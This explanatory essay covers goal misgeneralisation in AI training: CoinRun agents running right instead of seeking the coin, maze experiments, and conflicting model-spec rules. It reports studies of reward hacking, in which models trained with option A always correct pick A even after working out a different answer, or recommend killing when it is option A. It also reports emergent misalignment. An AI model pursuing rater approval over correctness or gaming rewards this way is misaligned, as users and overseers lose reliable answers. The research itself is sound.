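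If pretraining makes both goals easy to express, neither is much simpler than the other, and a few labels can decide between them. Suppose correctness is 20 bits simpler than approval, so the odds start at about a million to one in favour of correctness. For the learner that assumes a 5% error rate, each copyable mistake multiplies the odds of approval by 19. It takes five such mistakes to make approval the more likely goal. That is half a per cent of 1,000 labels, far below the error rates of most human raters.

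A real network may tolerate more errors, since training often stops before it reaches the best fit. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favoured honesty when the labels were perfect would have some margin for error. A method that needs less data would have a larger margin. For example, if a method can learn honest reporting from 10,000 labels, it should tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

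They suggest several ways to stay within such a margin. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident it is worse than an alternative, and another AI could point out why a confident judgment might be mistaken. Engineers could also look for the few labels that most influence whether a model learns to imitate people, then recheck or delete them.

In the citation example, raters who recognised that they couldn't judge the 50 misleading answers would leave them unlabelled. Correctness and approval would then both fit all 950 remaining labels, so even removing every mistake wouldn't make the training data favour correctness. If the raters recognised only 40, the other ten would still favour approval by about six trillion to one for the learner that weighs probabilities.

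## Two goals that earn the same reward in training

Once the mistaken labels are gone, only the learner's inductive bias determines whether it learns to pursue correctness or approval. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a similar effect in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The character earns points only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10.

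Researchers trained a neural network to play a video game for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every level. When they then put the coin in random places, the trained agent still ran to the end and usually ignored the coin.

*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The agent still avoided the enemies, so it had not forgotten how to play, and its reward in training was correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this result, that training in any environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with an unintended goal.

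### What the agent had learned

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin on 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and got stuck less often. On one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

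The agent might have been heading for the wall instead of just running right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which suggests its goal was to run right. But their training method also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the critic and the part of the system that chose the agent's actions had learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

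Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that offer more frequent signs of progress. An agent can make progress to the right at almost every step but can collect a coin only once per level. This explanation is plausible, but the CoinRun experiments don't test it directly.

### How many exceptions overturn a bias

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past it much less often, and higher percentages reduced this further.

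A learner with no error tolerance would need only one level on which running right misses the coin to tell the two goals apart. Here 2% is about 2,000 levels, but they barely change the total reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it on 59% of the changed levels, it earns about 99.2% as much as an equally skilled agent that looks for coins. A difference of less than 1% in reward was therefore enough to remove most of the bias.

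Other games need more exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels on which the intended goal and a rival goal required different behaviour.

| Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
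| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish it usually sits on | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect the keys that open them | About 10% |

They also prove that a small share may not be enough. Suppose an agent's average score on a level lies between 0 and 1, and the goals call for different behaviour on a share α of the levels. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so

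shortfall from the best average score ≤ α

If training accepts any agent whose score is within an error tolerance ε of the best, it can accept this one whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias. The tenfold difference between the mazes suggests that this bias matters too, since it may be much stronger for a corner than for a dish.

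The kind of exception also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere. Few coins were far from the end, but most levels gave some evidence that the end wasn't the goal. A similar change worked less well in Langosco and colleagues' maze. They placed cheese in a gradually larger region around one corner, and the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

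### When the right answer is always A

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the right answer. Every reward in training was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

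After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on shuffled options got 67% right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models worked out the right answer but still chose A. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but selected A. An AI judge found mismatches like this in 66% of the model's test answers. A stricter check, which searched for the correct number in the model's working, found them in 19%.

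However, the two strategies did not earn quite the same reward. Always choosing A was rewarded every time, while trying to solve the problem was rewarded only when the model succeeded. For a model that solves 67% of the problems, always choosing A earns about 50% more reward than trying to solve them. The first stage of training also required the model to answer without any working, which made the problems harder to solve. Part of the collapse may therefore reflect a real difference in reward instead of a bias. This could help explain why the strongest Qwen models resisted the collapse, but Llama-3.1-8B was also good at the problems and did not resist it.

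### Broad rules and narrow ones

This training is consistent with both a narrow rule, "choose A in maths problems", and a broad one, "choose A". Mishra and colleagues used 50 questions on subjects such as biology and management to test which rule the models had learned. Qwen2.5-1.5B had mostly learned the broad rule. It chose A on 77% of the questions, compared with 27% for the copy trained on shuffled options.

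They also asked for help choosing between two careers, honest work and killing people for money. The same model recommended killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B, so the recommendation depended on the option's position rather than its content. Most of the larger models almost never recommended killing in either position.

Another 200 training steps on shuffled maths problems only partly repaired some models. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects. The new problems contradicted "choose A in maths" but gave no direct evidence about other subjects, so the answers there again depended on the learner's bias.

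A more worrying case is *emergent misalignment*, in which extra training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, even though a narrow rule about code would fit the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested 29 learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that fitted the data at least as well while doing less damage elsewhere.

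The schedules were tested on only one model and one subject, so a narrow solution may exist that none of them reached. A second result suggests that the broad tendency was partly there before the extra training. The researchers could predict how well a model would behave on the test questions after that training from its internal activity on the same questions before it. This helps locate the bias but doesn't explain why models have it.

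### When written rules conflict

Companies also write rules for the behaviour they want and use them in training. If two rules contradict each other, there may be no answer that satisfies both, as with the rater whose preferences formed a circle. If the rules leave a gap, very different answers may all be acceptable, and the model's bias determines which one it gives.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for both problems. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three AI models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. To make the requests harder, the researchers added versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one, a user with a board meeting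 in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divided them more. If six models scored 2 and six scored 5, the result would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. Among 300,000 varied requests, at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The researchers had designed every request to force a conflict, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

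To connect disagreement with faults in the rules, they checked OpenAI's five models against the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Three AI judges read the whole document and voted on each answer. In the table, an answer fails if most judges either found that it broke the rules or couldn't tell whether it did.

| Requests | All five pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
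|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the rules are probably at fault. Some of their examples support this. If a user asks for information that could help either research or an attack, refusing would go against a rule to assume good intentions, but helping would go against safety rules. Other examples show gaps in the rules. OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges passed every answer.

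Most of the disagreement doesn't fit either description, though. On 77% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, at least one model passed and at least one failed. Unless the judges were wrong, an acceptable answer existed and some models didn't give it. The estimate of how often all five models fail also depends heavily on how the judges' votes are combined. On the requests with the most disagreement, it was 9.7% by majority vote but 49.4% if a single judge's objection could fail an answer.

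### What company differences reveal about bias

Models from different companies also tended to favour different values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth and critical thinking. The models differed on other values, such as business effectiveness, but those differences were not clearly split by company.

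We can't attribute these patterns to inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text, later training data or each company's rules could have caused them, and the companies differ in all three. The measurement also relied heavily on Claude models, since the list of values came from their conversations and Claude 4 Opus named the values in each answer.

Comparing models from the same company rules out different rulebooks as an explanation. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were trained to follow the same Model Spec, yet they disagreed strongly on almost 22,000 requests, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Differences in size or training data could still explain the disagreement. Isolating the bias would require training different models on identical feedback, as Mao and colleagues did in their experiments with random rewards.

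### Testing for the difference

Designers can't choose between two goals if they don't know that both fit the training reward. One way to find out is to test the system in situations unlike those in training. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes using several partial measures of the intended behaviour, training on some and testing on the rest. For example, a company could train a coding model to write programs that run correctly and quickly, then test it with a security review that wasn't used in training.

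A test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behavior in that test. Moving the coin distinguished "get the coin" from "run right", but distinguishing "run right" from "go to the wall" required a wall the agent could get past. A test also cannot settle which goal the designers meant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That choice is a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines and correct if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training rewards were the same for both goals.

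Software can search for situations that distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels where the agents fell furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels appear more often in training. In the corner maze, this reduced the share of distinguishing levels needed from about 10% to 1% or less. The strongest version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

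That version had access to the best possible score on each level. When the same method had to estimate the best score in the maze with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires correct rewards in the rare situations it finds. If nobody has decided what the system should do in one of those situations, there is no correct score to compare the system's score with.

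### Asking which goal was meant

A system can also ask a person to choose between the remaining goals. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with an algorithm owned by the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no rewards. The algorithm compared images from these levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.

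An agent that pursued the average of the two goals got the coin on 65.4% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. The researchers then describe showing a person one image typical of each goal and asking which goal is right. With the coin goal selected, the agent got the coin on 71.7% of levels. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, we can't tell how many of those misses were due to a lack of skill.

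One answer was enough because there were only two candidates. Choosing among 1,000 would take at least ten yes-or-no answers, even if each question halved the remaining candidates. The method also fails if the intended goal isn't on the list. Here, the algorithm found the right pair of goals only after it had seen levels on which they differed. A question about a level with the coin at the end would not have distinguished the two goals, like the questions that Xie and colleagues' robot learner skips.

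### Stating priorities in advance

Designers can also write down which considerations should take priority. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also updates the *chain of command*, the rules for deciding which instructions apply and resolving conflicts between them.

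The chain of command works well for conflicts between people with different authority. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. If a developer limits a chatbot to cooking and a user asks it about tax, the developer's restriction applies. But ranking the sources can't settle a conflict between two rules with the same authority.

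Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict and complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer. Such examples resemble CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, because a model could get them right under many different priorities. An example in which honesty conflicts with care would be more informative.

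The Spec also leaves some choices to the user. If a user may later regret sending an angry email, the model should say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. Raising the possibility is a way to ask about the user's goal, and it works when the user is the right person to answer. The user's answer can't settle what the model owes the email's recipient.

Even an explicit priority needs interpretation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, any two of the three judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, although all three were given the same rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote it. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that it left out well-established science. Ranking accuracy above helpfulness wouldn't have resolved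 this, because the judges disagreed about whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.
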